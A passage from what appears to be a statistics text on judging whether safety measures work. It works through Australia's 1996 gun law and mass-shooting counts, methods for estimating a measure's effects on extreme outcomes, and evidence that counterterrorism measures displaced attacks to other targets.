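One version of this comparison tests for effects at false dates. Ramchand and Saunders describe how Ukert, Andreyeva and Branas applied the method from Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) to data from 1979 to 1996, before the agreement could have had much effect. They found "significant" effects on firearm suicides and total firearm deaths for several imaginary laws dated between 1991 and 1994. A different time-series model, which allows for trends that drift at random, did not produce these false effects.

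In another version, an analyst could repeat the synthetic-control study for each of the 28 untreated countries as though it had passed Australia's law in 1996. If several had gaps as large as Australia's, Australia's would be unremarkable. Even if Australia's were the largest of the 29, the P-value would be 1/29, or about 3.4%, so a short list of comparison places can never provide very strong evidence.

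A third kind of comparison uses outcomes that the mitigation shouldn't affect. In a 2006 study, Chapman and colleagues found that the decline in firearm suicide sped up from about 3% to 7% a year after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement. Suicide by other methods, which had been rising by 2.3% a year, began to fall by 4.1% a year. A gun law can't easily explain the second change, and Ramchand and Saunders suggest that a national youth suicide strategy may have contributed to both. But Leigh and Neill found in 2010 that firearm suicides fell more in states where people handed in more guns per head, which a national strategy doesn't obviously explain.

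### Why 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 32,000 are both right

The main aim of Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement was to prevent mass shootings. Chapman, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Fatal firearm incidents before and after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement*, counted 13 shootings that killed at least five people, not including the gunman, in the 18 years before the agreement and none in the 22 years after. They estimated that if the rate of such shootings had not changed, the chance of this pattern would have been about 1 in 200,000.

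The simpler formula for lulls in an earlier section gives a different answer, putting the chance that all 13 shootings fell in the first 18 of the 40 years at $(18/40)^{13}$, or about 1 in 32,000. *Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping* (Free Range Stats, 2019), a statistics blog post that reworks the study, gives the exact periods as 210 and 260 months. With those, the chance is 1 in 35,000.

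Chapman and colleagues used a *likelihood-ratio test*, which compares how probable the record is with two separate rates, one for each period, and with a single constant rate. The record is 35,314 times more probable with two rates, which is the reciprocal of the simple calculation's result. A standard formula converts this ratio into a P-value of 0.0000047, or about 1 in 210,000. The formula is an approximation for large samples, but simulating 20 million histories gave a similar figure, about 1 in 145,000.

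Most of the difference comes from how the two methods treat the total. The simple calculation fixes it at 13 shootings and varies only when they happened, while the simulation lets the total vary too. At a constant rate, the first period would have 5.8 shootings on average and the second 7.2. To look as extreme as the real record, a simulated history usually needs at least 13 in the first period, which has a 0.7% chance, and none in the second, which has a 0.075% chance. The chance of both is about 1 in 190,000. The total isn't evidence of whether the rate changed, so the simple calculation's figure is arguably fairer. Leaving out Port Arthur, which triggered the law, raises that figure to about 1 in 16,000.

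All these figures give the probability of the observed record *if* the rate was constant and shootings were independent. The University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) gives 1 in 200,000 as the odds that the absence of shootings was "due to chance", which is a different claim. The figures also can't show whether the law or something else ended the shootings.

### A violent decade

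Samara McPhedran, the best-known critic of these conclusions, argues that the period just before the agreement was abnormal. In the data that Free Range Stats used, 11 of the 13 shootings happened between June 1987 and April 1996, four of them in the last seven months of 1987. McPhedran has suggested that the later lull was "a return to a more 'normal' state of affairs", in other words, regression to the mean over roughly a decade.

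She repeated the argument after the shooting at Bondi in December 2025. In *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns out of the Hands of Terrorists*, a submission to Queensland's parliament, McPhedran (2026) counts shootings with at least four deaths over a longer period.

| Period | Mass shootings | Per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1986 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1987–1996 | 9 | 9 |
| 1997–2025 | 4 | 1.4 |

Chapman and colleagues had tested for clustering by comparing the largest number of shootings in any window of up to 18 months with simulated records in which shootings were independent. After they allowed for the number of windows, the P-value was 0.095, which is weak evidence of clustering. But they designed the test to detect copycat shootings that follow within months, so it does not address McPhedran's argument about a wave lasting ten years.

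The choice of baseline greatly changes the answer. Chapman and colleagues recorded two shootings in the 101 months before June 1987. If that was the normal rate, the chance that both would fall in those months and none in the 260 months after the reform is $(101/361)^2$, or about 8%. The figure of 1 in 200,000 therefore depends on the assumption that the violent decade would have continued or come back without the reform.

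Neither side can show whether the wave of shootings would have ended without the ban. McPhedran points out that nobody knows what started the wave, so it is hard to be sure that the ban stopped it. But not knowing the cause also makes it hard to say that the wave would have ended by itself in 1996. Some states had already tightened their laws after shootings in Melbourne and Sydney (*Mass shootings and firearm control*, 2020), so the "before" period was not entirely free of the mitigation.

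### New Zealand as the comparison

In 2011 McPhedran and Baker compared Australia with New Zealand. Both countries had a cluster of mass shootings in the late 1980s and the 1990s, followed by more than a decade with none, although only Australia had banned semi-automatics. In *Mass Shootings* (2011), a press release from WiSH, a shooting and hunting group she chaired, McPhedran suggested that high unemployment might explain the clusters and that economic recovery might explain why they ended.

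Ramchand and Saunders reply that New Zealand had tightened its own gun laws in 1992, so it wasn't an untreated case. The change followed the 1990 killings at Aramoana, where the gunman used two semi-automatic rifles, according to Thorp's *Principal Firearms Incidents* (1997). The law can't explain the whole pattern, since another mass shooting happened in February 1997, but it means that a comparison with New Zealand is between two reforms.

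A more basic problem is that New Zealand had too few mass shootings to establish that they became less likely, which the comparison requires. There were four from 1980 to February 1997 and none in the remaining 13 years of McPhedran and Baker's record. If the rate had been constant, the chance of all four falling in the first 17 years would be $(17/30)^4$, or about 10%. The country had also had a long lull before, with no massacre from 1941 until Aramoana, according to *The 1997 Review of Firearms Control*.

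A difference-in-differences calculation gives an even wider range. Australia's count went from 12 to 0 and New Zealand's from 4 to 0. With a half added to each count, a common way to handle zeros, the 95% interval for the effect of Australia's law runs from a 99% reduction to a 21-fold increase. New Zealand's record therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that the law worked.

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The comparison had relied mainly on New Zealand staying free of mass shootings while people there had access to these guns, and this was no longer true. By the end of 2019, Australia had had three shootings with at least four deaths each since the agreement, and 14 people had died in them. New Zealand, with about a fifth of the population, had had only the Christchurch attack since February 1997. That would fit a ban that makes the worst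 attacks less deadly, but a single attack is very weak evidence about the tail of a severity distribution.

### Four deaths or five

Alpers and Ghazarian (2019), in *Australia's 'Perfect Storm' of Gun Control*, write that in 1996 the common definition of a mass shooting was five or more deaths, not counting the gunman's. That definition predates the results, but it leaves out most family killings, including the 2014 case in Lockhart, New South Wales, where a farmer shot four members of his family and then himself. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* objects that four deaths is the more usual minimum.

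The next table extends the comparison to the end of 2025 and leaves out Port Arthur. The first row uses Chapman and colleagues' list, and the others use McPhedran's counts.

| Minimum deaths | Earlier period | Shootings before | Shootings after | Chance of so few afterwards at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1979 to mid-1996 | 12 | 2 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 4 | 1980–1996 | 11 | 4 | 1 in 220 |
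| 4 | 1964–1996 | 11 | 4 | 1 in 10 |

Lowering the threshold weakens the evidence, and starting the record in 1964 weakens it much more. Missing cases from the 1960s and 1970s may partly explain this, since they would make the early rate look too low. Australia's population was also smaller then, so the same number of shootings meant a higher rate per person.

Another problem is that the first two rows are inconsistent. Every shooting with at least five deaths also has at least four, so the lower threshold should give at least as many shootings before the law, yet it gives one fewer. The two lists must differ in which events they count. One known dispute is whether to count attacks by gunmen who move between places. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years* (2018) disagrees with the criminologist Gary Kleck, who classified these attacks as "sprees", and defends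 counting them as mass shootings.

The two later shootings in the first row are the killing of six members of a family at Osmington, Western Australia, in May 2018 and the Bondi attack. They refute any claim that the reforms had made mass shootings impossible, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that the reforms made them rarer. Chapman and colleagues had tested their result by adding one more shooting, and it remained highly significant. Chapman (2026), in *“Decent law abiding shooters” pose no public risk. Oh wait*, compares the two shootings with the 16 that the old rate would have produced by 2018. McPhedran interprets the same events as bringing the rate since 1996 back to roughly what it was before 1987. Both readings fit the count because they differ only in the baseline they use.

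If the ban worked by removing rapid-fire guns, shootings with those guns should have declined more than other shootings. Ramchand and Saunders report that five of the 15 mass shootings between 1987 and 2019 involved a semi-automatic rifle, none of them after 1997. Early reports from Bondi also fit this pattern. In *What Australia’s gun law response means for New Zealand* (December 2025), Gillespie wrote that the attackers had apparently used several standard firearms and no semi-automatic rifles. But *A critical Response* argues that many of the earlier gunmen used weapons that remained legal, or killed so few people in each place that any gun would have been enough. If so, the ban itself could explain only part of the decline in mass shootings, and the rest would have to be due to the licensing and storage rules or the end of the wave.

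### When a single comparison case helps

One comparison case can refute an absolute claim, but estimating how much a mitigation helped is harder. For example, if supporters of a law argue that massacres always continue without it, a single country where massacres clearly stopped without it proves them wrong.

Suppose a company owns two similar mines, each with hundreds of recorded rockfalls a year, and installs new roof supports in one of them. The mines have the same managers, reporting rules and equipment, and their rockfall rates have risen and fallen together for a decade. If the company chose the mine by lottery, or at least not because of a recent accident, the other mine is a very good guide to what would have happened without the supports. It is less reliable for collapses that kill dozens of miners than for ordinary rockfalls, because there may never have been such a collapse at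 either mine.

A single comparison case misleads when it has only a handful of incidents, as New Zealand did, or when it introduces a mitigation of its own. It also misleads when the mitigation's benefits spread to it, as supporters of the year-2000 repairs argued, or when the mitigation pushes harm across the border into it. It also matters why a place went without the mitigation. New Zealand's police minister attended the 1995 meeting on uniform gun laws, and Ghazarian's *Christchurch mosque shooting* reports that New Zealand was the only jurisdiction there that declined to join. If a government declines because it sees little danger, and it is right, its good record afterwards shows that the danger there was low, not that the mitigation was unnecessary elsewhere.

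## Estimating causal effects on extreme outcomes

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control usually estimate how a mitigation changed an average or a rate. The mitigation's effect on the most severe incidents can be much larger or smaller, or in the opposite direction. In the next table, incident costs follow a Pareto distribution, and the mitigation lowers the minimum cost from $10 million to $5 million and the tail index from 2 to 1.5. The 1-in-100 cost is the cost that one incident in 100 exceeds.

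| | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $20 million | $15 million |
| Median cost | $14 million | $8 million |
| 1-in-10 cost | $32 million | $23 million |
| 1-in-100 cost | $100 million | $108 million |
| 1-in-1,000 cost | $316 million | $500 million |

An analyst comparing averages would report a 25% saving, although the 1-in-1,000 cost rose by 58%. This could happen if an automatic control system handles routine faults well but leaves its operators out of practice for serious ones. *Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a treatment lowers the mean but also reduces the tail index from 10 to 5.

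Effects can also be weaker in the tail. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) found that smoking in pregnancy greatly lowered typical birth weights but had no apparent effect on the very lowest ones. Prenatal care showed the reverse pattern. Selection may explain the smoking result, since the mothers who smoked may have been those confident of a healthy baby.

### Quantile treatment effects

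Let $Q_1(p)$ be the severity that a share $p$ of incidents would exceed if every case had the mitigation, and $Q_0(p)$ the same severity if none did. The *quantile treatment effect* is the difference:

$$\delta(p)=Q_1(p)-Q_0(p).$$

In the table, the effect is a fall of $6 million at the median and a rise of $184 million at the 1-in-1,000 level.

The quantile treatment effect compares two distributions, not the same incidents with and without the mitigation. Suppose that without sprinklers a fire in factory A would cost $10 million and one in factory B $1 million, and that with sprinklers the costs would be reversed. The quantile treatment effect is zero at every quantile, although sprinklers changed the cost of each fire by $9 million. Interpreting it as the effect on a particular fire requires *rank invariance*, which means that sprinklers don't change the order of the fires from worst to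 least severe. A regulator who only wants to know how bad the 1-in-1,000 fire will be doesn't need this assumption.

### Weighting, the causal Hill estimator and extrapolation

Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, developed a method for estimating $\delta(p)$ when $p$ is so small that the record may contain no case that extreme. Suppose there are 200 fires in old factories and 200 in new ones, and sprinklers were present at 160 of the old-factory fires but only 40 of the new-factory fires. If old factories have worse fires, simply comparing fires with and without sprinklers can make sprinklers look harmful.

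1. Estimate each case's probability of treatment, $\pi_i$, from its known characteristics. Statisticians call this the *propensity score*. Here it is 0.8 for old factories and 0.2 for new ones.
2. Weight each treated case by $1/\pi_i$ and each untreated case by $1/(1-\pi_i)$. The 160 sprinkler fires in old factories count as 1.25 fires each and the 40 in new factories as 5 each, so both kinds of factory now count as 200 fires.
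3. Choose an intermediate share $t$, such as 10%, and find the severity $\hat Q_1(t)$ that this share of the weighted treated cases exceeds.
4. Estimate the shape of the treated tail with the *causal Hill estimator*, where $x_i$ is severity, $n$ is the number of cases, and $D_i$ is 1 for treated cases and 0 for others:

$$\hat\gamma_1=\frac{1}{nt}\sum_{x_i>\hat Q_1(t)}\frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\,\ln\frac{x_i}{\hat Q_1(t)}.$$

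5. Extrapolate from the intermediate share to the extreme one:

$$\hat Q_1(p)=\hat Q_1(t)\left(\frac{t}{p}\right)^{\hat\gamma_1}.$$

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the untreated cases, with $(1-D_i)/(1-\pi_i)$ as the weight, and subtract.

The causal Hill estimator is a weighted version of the ordinary Hill estimator, and it estimates the shape $\gamma=1/a$ rather than the tail index $a$. If the 1-in-10 fire costs $2 million with sprinklers and the shape is 0.5, the 1-in-1,000 fire costs $2\times100^{0.5}=\$20$ million. If the 1-in-10 fire costs $3 million without sprinklers and the shape is 0.67, the 1-in-1,000 fire costs about $65 million. Sprinklers therefore reduce the cost by an estimated $1 million at the 1-in-10 level and about $45 million at the 1-in-1,000 level.

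The method relies on three main assumptions. First, among cases with the same known characteristics, treatment must be unrelated to how severe the outcome would have been with or without it. Data can't confirm this. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being treated and some chance of being untreated, and data can reveal if this fails. Third, the severity distributions with and without treatment must both have heavy tails that approach a power law quickly enough for the fit at the intermediate level to hold further out.

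Deuber and colleagues tested the method on simulated records of 1,000 to 5,000 cases. Their most extreme target was a severity so high that, on average, fewer than one case per record would exceed it. The method had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect close to 90% of the time. At the most extreme levels, the intervals from an earlier method that did not extrapolate missed the true effect much more often.

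Deuber and colleagues then applied their method to the hourly wages of 805 American men at age 30, of whom 432 had gone to college. The propensity score used 19 variables, including test scores, school grades and parents' education. College appeared to raise the highest wages. At the 1-in-1,000 level, the confidence interval was considerably narrower than the earlier method's. They acknowledge that they may not have fully controlled for cognitive ability.

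*Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to these data and reported an effect of $18.13 an hour at the 1-in-100 level and $44.21 at the 1-in-1,000 level. The larger figure depends heavily on extrapolation, because a sample of 805 men contains, on average, fewer than one man above the 1-in-1,000 wage. Extrapolating from the 1-in-16 wage to the 1-in-1,000 wage multiplies it by 2.8 for men with college, whose estimated shape is 0.25, and by 1.9 for men without college, whose estimated shape is 0.15. Much of the growth in the effect therefore comes from the difference between two uncertain shape estimates.

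### Extensions published in 2026

An average effect on the tail can hide large differences between groups. Wang and colleagues estimated extreme effects separately for men with different characteristics. At the 1-in-100 level, the effect of college on wages ranged from about $10 to $30 an hour. The effect was over $7 higher for men from the Northeast, and over $12 higher for men at the 70th percentile of one test than for men at the 30th, but it differed little by family income.

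Estimating effects on extreme outcomes requires a lot of data. In simulations with 1,000 cases and a target beyond the range of the data, Wang and colleagues' more stable estimator had errors 29% to 59% larger than ordinary quantile regression in two of three designs. With 50,000 cases, its errors were smaller in all three designs.

Another problem is that adding a constant to every outcome changes the causal Hill estimate, even though it leaves the true effect unchanged. Losses of $10 million and $20 million have a ratio of 2, but after adding $10 million to each the ratio is 1.5, so the tail looks thinner. This could matter when one insurer records the full loss and another subtracts a fixed excess. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, solve the problem by measuring each severity from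 a high quantile instead of from zero. They also extrapolate from the gap between two quantiles, with shares $t>b>p$:

$$Q(p)\approx Q(t)+\bigl[Q(b)-Q(t)\bigr]\frac{(t/p)^{\gamma}-1}{(t/b)^{\gamma}-1}.$$

A constant added to every outcome cancels out of the gap in brackets and shifts $Q(p)$ by the same amount, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's estimate from the other's. However, the estimate is more variable because only the cases beyond the higher quantile contribute to the shape estimate. The original method is usually preferable for deaths, which have a natural zero.

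The causal Hill estimator, like the ordinary Hill estimator, always gives a heavy tail. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) uses a generalised Pareto tail instead. Its method solves one weighted equation that combines information from many quantile levels, using observed data for the main part of the distribution and the fitted curve for the tail.

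In their simulations with 1,000 cases and normally distributed outcomes, the typical error at the most extreme level was about 3 with the new method and 16 with the causal Hill estimator. In a comparable heavy-tailed design, the errors were 39 and 69, respectively. But the new method underestimated the effect in all three heavy-tailed designs. In one of them, its average error was −16.5, compared with 6.4 for the causal Hill estimator, although the new method's estimates varied much less. An analyst worried about rare disasters should check for this bias by simulating data similar to the real record.

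### Changes-in-changes

Propensity scores are of little use when a whole country adopts a mitigation at once. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens proposed *changes-in-changes* in 2006 for data collected from a treated group and a comparison group before and after treatment. It resembles difference-in-differences but allows large and small outcomes to change by different amounts.

Suppose the 1-in-20 incident cost $8 million in the treated region before a new rule. In the comparison region, one incident in 50 exceeded $8 million in the same period, and the 1-in-50 cost later fell to $6 million. The method assumes that the treated region's $8 million would also have become $6 million without the rule. If its 1-in-20 cost actually fell to $4 million, the estimated effect is a $2 million reduction, half of the simple before-and-after change. With $T$ for the treated group, $C$ for the comparison group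 and $S$ for the survival function, the counterfactual is

$$Q_{T,\text{after}}^{\,0}(p)=Q_{C,\text{after}}\Bigl(S_{C,\text{before}}\bigl(Q_{T,\text{before}}(p)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This requires that incidents with the same underlying seriousness would have the same severity in both groups at any given time, and that the mix of underlying seriousness within each group does not change. The comparison group's range of seriousness must also cover the treated group's. If the treated region had a 1,000-death disaster and nothing in the comparison region could have killed more than 100 people, we cannot tell from the data how the disaster's severity would have changed.

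Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Extreme Changes in Changes*, recommend the usual estimator only between about the 5th and 95th percentiles. For more extreme outcomes, they fit power-law tails to both groups in both periods. Their formula implies a simple rule for the treated group's tail index without the mitigation:

$$a_{T,\text{after}}^{\,0}=a_{T,\text{before}}\times\frac{a_{C,\text{after}}}{a_{C,\text{before}}}.$$

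If the index rose 20% in the comparison region, from 1.2 to 1.44, the same percentage rise would have taken the treated region from 1.5 to 1.8 without the mitigation. An observed index of 1.8 in the treated region would then be no evidence that the mitigation worked.

Testing for an effect on the index now involves four estimates instead of two. With $n$ tail events in each group and period, the standard error of the log ratio is about $\sqrt{4/n}$, so the test requires twice the $n$ of a simple before-and-after test. Detecting a doubling of the index with 80% power requires about 65 tail events in each of the four sets, and detecting a rise from 1.5 to 2 requires about 380 in each, or roughly 1,500 in total.

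### Distributional synthetic controls

Gunsilius (2020), in *Distributional synthetic controls*, extended synthetic control from averages to whole distributions. The method gives each comparison place one weight, chosen so that a weighted average of their quantiles matches the treated place as closely as possible before the mitigation. It then applies the same weights afterwards:

$$Q_{T,\text{after}}^{\,0}(p)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,Q_{j,\text{after}}(p),\qquad \lambda_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_j=1.$$

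If two places have equal weights and 1-in-100 costs of $10 million and $30 million, the synthetic 1-in-100 cost is the average, $20 million. Pooling their incidents would give a different answer. Gunsilius illustrates the difference with four narrow bell curves centred on −4, −2, 2 and 4. Averaging their quantiles gives a bell curve centred on 0, while pooling them gives four separate peaks and nothing near 0.

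The method doesn't require following the same individuals over time, as *disco* (2025), a paper on software for the method, points out. That suits incident records, because each incident happens only once. But the method needs several comparison places. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) notes that a single comparison place always gets a weight of 1, so the counterfactual is that place's later distribution and the earlier data make no difference.

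Heavy tails are a more serious problem. Gunsilius assumes finite variances, which for a power law means a tail index above 2. The indices given earlier for nuclear accident costs, wars and terrorist attacks are all well below that. A physical limit on harm makes the variance finite, but one or two enormous incidents can still largely determine the weights, because the weights minimise squared differences between quantiles. The comparison place with the heaviest tail also dominates the weighted average far enough into the tail, even if its weight is small.

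| Method | What it assumes about the tail without the mitigation |
|---|---|
| Causal Hill estimator with extrapolation | It follows a power law, and similar untreated cases show what it would have been |
| Changes-in-changes | Each severity would have changed as it did in the comparison group, whose range of seriousness covers the treated group's |
| Extreme changes-in-changes | The same, with power-law tails in both groups and both periods |
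| Distributional synthetic controls | It has a finite variance, and the mixture of places that matched it before would have kept matching it |

### How little data a safety record leaves

These methods suit mitigations adopted by only some of a large number of similar factories, hospitals or vehicles. They are poorly suited to evaluating one national law using data on a dozen disasters. If the law covers everyone after a certain date, the probability of treatment is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards, so weighting is impossible. Changes-in-changes can handle a single law, but a dozen disasters split across two groups and two periods leave about three for each group in each period. Even thousands of smaller incidents would not rule out that something else changed in the one country that passed the law.

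The example of 400 factory fires has far more data than most disaster records, but it still leaves little in the tail. If the tail is the worst 10% of each group, there are about 20 fires with sprinklers and 20 without. Suppose that sprinklers have no effect and that both groups have a tail index of 1.5, or a shape of 0.67. The standard error of the logarithm of each estimated 1-in-1,000 cost is then approximately

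$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{1+\left(\ln\frac{t}{p}\right)^2}=\frac{0.67}{\sqrt{20}}\sqrt{1+(\ln100)^2}\approx0.70,$$

where $k$ is the number of tail fires. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two costs runs from an 86% reduction to a sevenfold increase. Unequal weights widen it further. The 200 sprinkler fires, with weights of 1.25 and 5, carry about as much information as 128 equally weighted ones. If the tail has the same mix, its 20 fires are worth about 13, and the upper end of the interval becomes an elevenfold increase.

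With so few tail events, the analyst should report the interval and not emphasize the central estimate. The usual formulas may also be inaccurate because they assume many tail observations. Sasaki and Wang (2021), in *Fixed-k Inference for Conditional Extremal Quantiles*, constructed intervals that remain valid with a small, fixed number of tail observations.

When either group has fewer than about 20 tail events, an analyst can usually defend only a bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. If none of 200 independent fires in buildings with sprinklers cost more than $50 million, the true share of fires above that cost is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, because a higher share would produce at least three such fires on average. The 1-in-50 fire therefore probably costs less than $50 million, but 200 fires are too few to set a similar limit on the 1-in-1,000 fire.

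### Incidents that never happened

An incident record contains only incidents that occurred. If a mitigation prevents mostly minor incidents, the remaining ones are more severe on average, even if the mitigation made none of them worse. Wildfire suppression can have this effect because it puts out mostly the less intense fires. Suppose a company randomly chooses 1,000 of its 2,000 sites to receive a mitigation.

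| | 1,000 sites without the mitigation | 1,000 sites with the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 80 | 20 |
| Severe incidents | 20 | 15 |
| Severe share of incidents | 20% | 43% |
| Severe incidents per 1,000 sites | 20 | 15 |

A quantile treatment effect calculated from the incidents alone could suggest that the mitigation did harm, even though it prevented five severe incidents. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups of sites comparable but not the subsets that go on to have incidents. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Changes-in-changes has the same problem, because preventing minor incidents changes the mix of underlying seriousness in the treated group.

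Even sprinklers may cause this bias, because they may put out some small fires before anyone reports them.

The solution is to include every site, with a severity of zero where nothing happened. The zeros don't affect the fitted tail as long as the intermediate quantile is above zero. If the company has severities only for incidents but knows the number of sites, it can convert per-site quantiles to per-incident ones. Without the mitigation, 10% of sites had an incident, so the cost that one site in 1,000 exceeds is the cost that one incident in 100 exceeds. With the mitigation, only 3.5% of sites had an incident, so the same per-site quantile is the cost that one incident in 35 exceeds. The company should compare these two costs.

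## Displacement and adaptation: evidence from counterterrorism

Attackers, unlike floods and rockfalls, adapt to the measures people take against them. If a government guards its airports, a group that had planned to hijack a plane may kidnap a diplomat instead, so hijackings can fall even if total harm doesn't. When harm is deliberate, an analyst who finds that a mitigation reduced one kind of incident therefore also has to check for displacement to other targets, methods, places or times.

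Much of the research on displacement in terrorism comes from the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler. They assumed that terrorist groups, like businesses, try to make the best use of scarce resources, Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. If one kind of attack requires more resources than before, a group will switch to another that needs fewer and achieves something similar. Enders calls this a *substitution effect*, and it should make other kinds of attack more common. Freezing a group's assets has an *income effect* instead, because it leaves less money for attacks of every kind, as he says in the University of Alabama's *Look for Reduction in Terrorist Attacks, but Expect More Deadly Incidents*. All kinds of attack should then become rarer.

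### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before then, there were more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that an analysis of hijackings alone found an immediate and lasting drop of almost 11 a quarter. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

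That rating does not cover what hijackers did instead. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at several types of attack together, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism (attacks that involve more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. They combined an interrupted time series with a *vector autoregression*, a model in which each type of attack can depend on earlier attacks of every type. With a single lag, such a model is

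$$y_t=c+A\,y_{t-1}+b\,D_t+e_t,$$

where $y_t$ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter $t$, $D_t$ is 0 before the policy and 1 after it, and $e_t$ is random variation. The vector $b$ holds the policy's immediate effects and the matrix $A$ describes how attacks in one quarter influence the next. The long-run effect is $(I-A)^{-1}b$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, suppose a policy directly prevents 10 hijackings a quarter and has no direct effect on kidnappings, but every two hijackings prevented lead to one more kidnapping in the next quarter. The long-run effect is then 10 fewer hijackings and 5 more kidnappings.

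Sandler reports estimates that metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds, and 7 more assassinations per quarter. That is a net increase of about 5 attacks a quarter across these three types, but threats and diplomatic incidents also fell, so terrorism may not have increased overall. Sandler considers the substitutes more harmful to society than the attacks they replaced. That may be true of typical attacks, but a hijacked airliner can carry hundreds of people, so preventing hijackings could still have thinned the tail of the severity distribution, though attack counts alone can't show whether it did.

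Protecting embassies had a similar result. After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and soldiers increased, because attackers waited until their targets left the secured compounds.

The evidence that metal detectors reduced hijackings is stronger than the evidence that they increased other attacks, though the fall in hijackings has other possible explanations. Landes reports in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Cuba, a common destination, also made hijacking a crime. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found in *Testing a rational choice model* (2005) that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after that change, but also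 that new attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and police at checkpoints.

The rise in other attacks is harder to attribute to metal detectors because terrorism was growing anyway. Sandler reproduces US State Department figures that average 290 transnational attacks a year from 1968 to 1972 and 423 from 1973 to 1979. Some of the extra kidnappings and assassinations would probably have happened without metal detectors, and there was no good comparison case once airports worldwide had them. Hijackers who only wanted to get to Cuba had no reason to switch to assassination. A better test would be whether the increase came from the groups that used to hijack planes.

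### Fewer attacks, more of them with casualties

Enders and Sandler reported in 2000 that transnational attacks had generally become less frequent after the Cold War, but that each was 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone. In State Department figures, attacks fell by a third, from an average of 536 a year in 1980–1991 to 361 in 1992–2000.

Applied to these counts, the 17-point increase would mean that the number of attacks with casualties rose if fewer than 35% of the earlier attacks had casualties, and fell if more than 35% did.

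The finding also concerns the lower end of the severity distribution, a shift from attacks without casualties to attacks with casualties. It provides little evidence about the tail. In the State Department figures, average deaths per attack rose only from 0.73 to 0.80 between the two periods. Without the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed 291 people, the later average would be 0.71.

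Sandler attributes the change largely to religious groups, which he says were more willing to cause casualties. According to the US National Science Foundation, he has also suggested that attackers who attacked people instead of facilities may have caused fewer incidents but more human harm. A shift from protected buildings to unprotected people is displacement, whereas the mix of active groups could have changed under any policy. Either change would raise the share of attacks with casualties. If displacement was the cause, the shift should be largest among groups whose usual targets had become better protected.

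### How severity differs between weapons and countries

Clauset and colleagues studied 10,878 terrorist attacks between 1968 and June 2006 that killed or injured at least one person. They found that power laws described the tail of the severity distribution for several types of weapon, and for both richer and poorer countries. Severity in the next table is the number of people killed or injured.

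| Attacks | Number | Threshold | Attacks in the tail | Tail index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 4,603 | 5 | 744 | 1.37 (0.05) |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 49 | 412 | 1.52 (0.07) |
| Knives | 254 | 3 | 52 | 1.6 (0.2) |
| Fire | 133 | 2 | 85 | 0.9 (0.1) |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1 | 19 | 0.5 (0.2) |
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 13 | 158 | 1.02 (0.09) |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 47 | 438 | 1.51 (0.07) |

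The severity distribution had a heavier tail in the OECD countries, but the thresholds differ so much that the indices partly describe different ranges of severity. The figure for chemical and biological weapons is based on 19 attacks, and the casualty count for the largest of them is too high.

These differences matter for displacement because switching weapons can greatly change the severity of an attack. About 8.5% of the bombings killed or injured at least 49 people, compared with about 0.7% of shootings as estimated from the fitted curve for firearms. If a gun law prevented 100 shootings with casualties but led to nine extra bombings, the total number of attacks would fall by 91, yet the expected number with at least 49 casualties would rise slightly. This assumes that the new bombings would be like past ones, which may be too pessimistic if the attackers have no experience with explosives.

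The exceedance rates for different weapons can be added to get a total rate, but tail indices can't be added or averaged in the same way. An analyst who studies displacement should therefore compare the total exceedance rate at several severities before looking at the tail index.

### A distribution that hardly moved

Clauset and colleagues also fitted the tail of deaths in overlapping two-year windows. The tail index stayed around 1 until 1998 and around 1.5 afterwards, with no consistent trend within either period. They concluded that the main features of the distribution had not changed substantially in 38.5 years, although those years included metal detectors, fortified embassies and the response to the September 11 attacks.

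The one clear shift in the severity distribution, a thinner tail, probably came from a change in how attacks were recorded. In 1998 a new organisation took over the database, which included many more domestic attacks from then on. Someone who didn't know this could have credited the thinner tail to government action that year.

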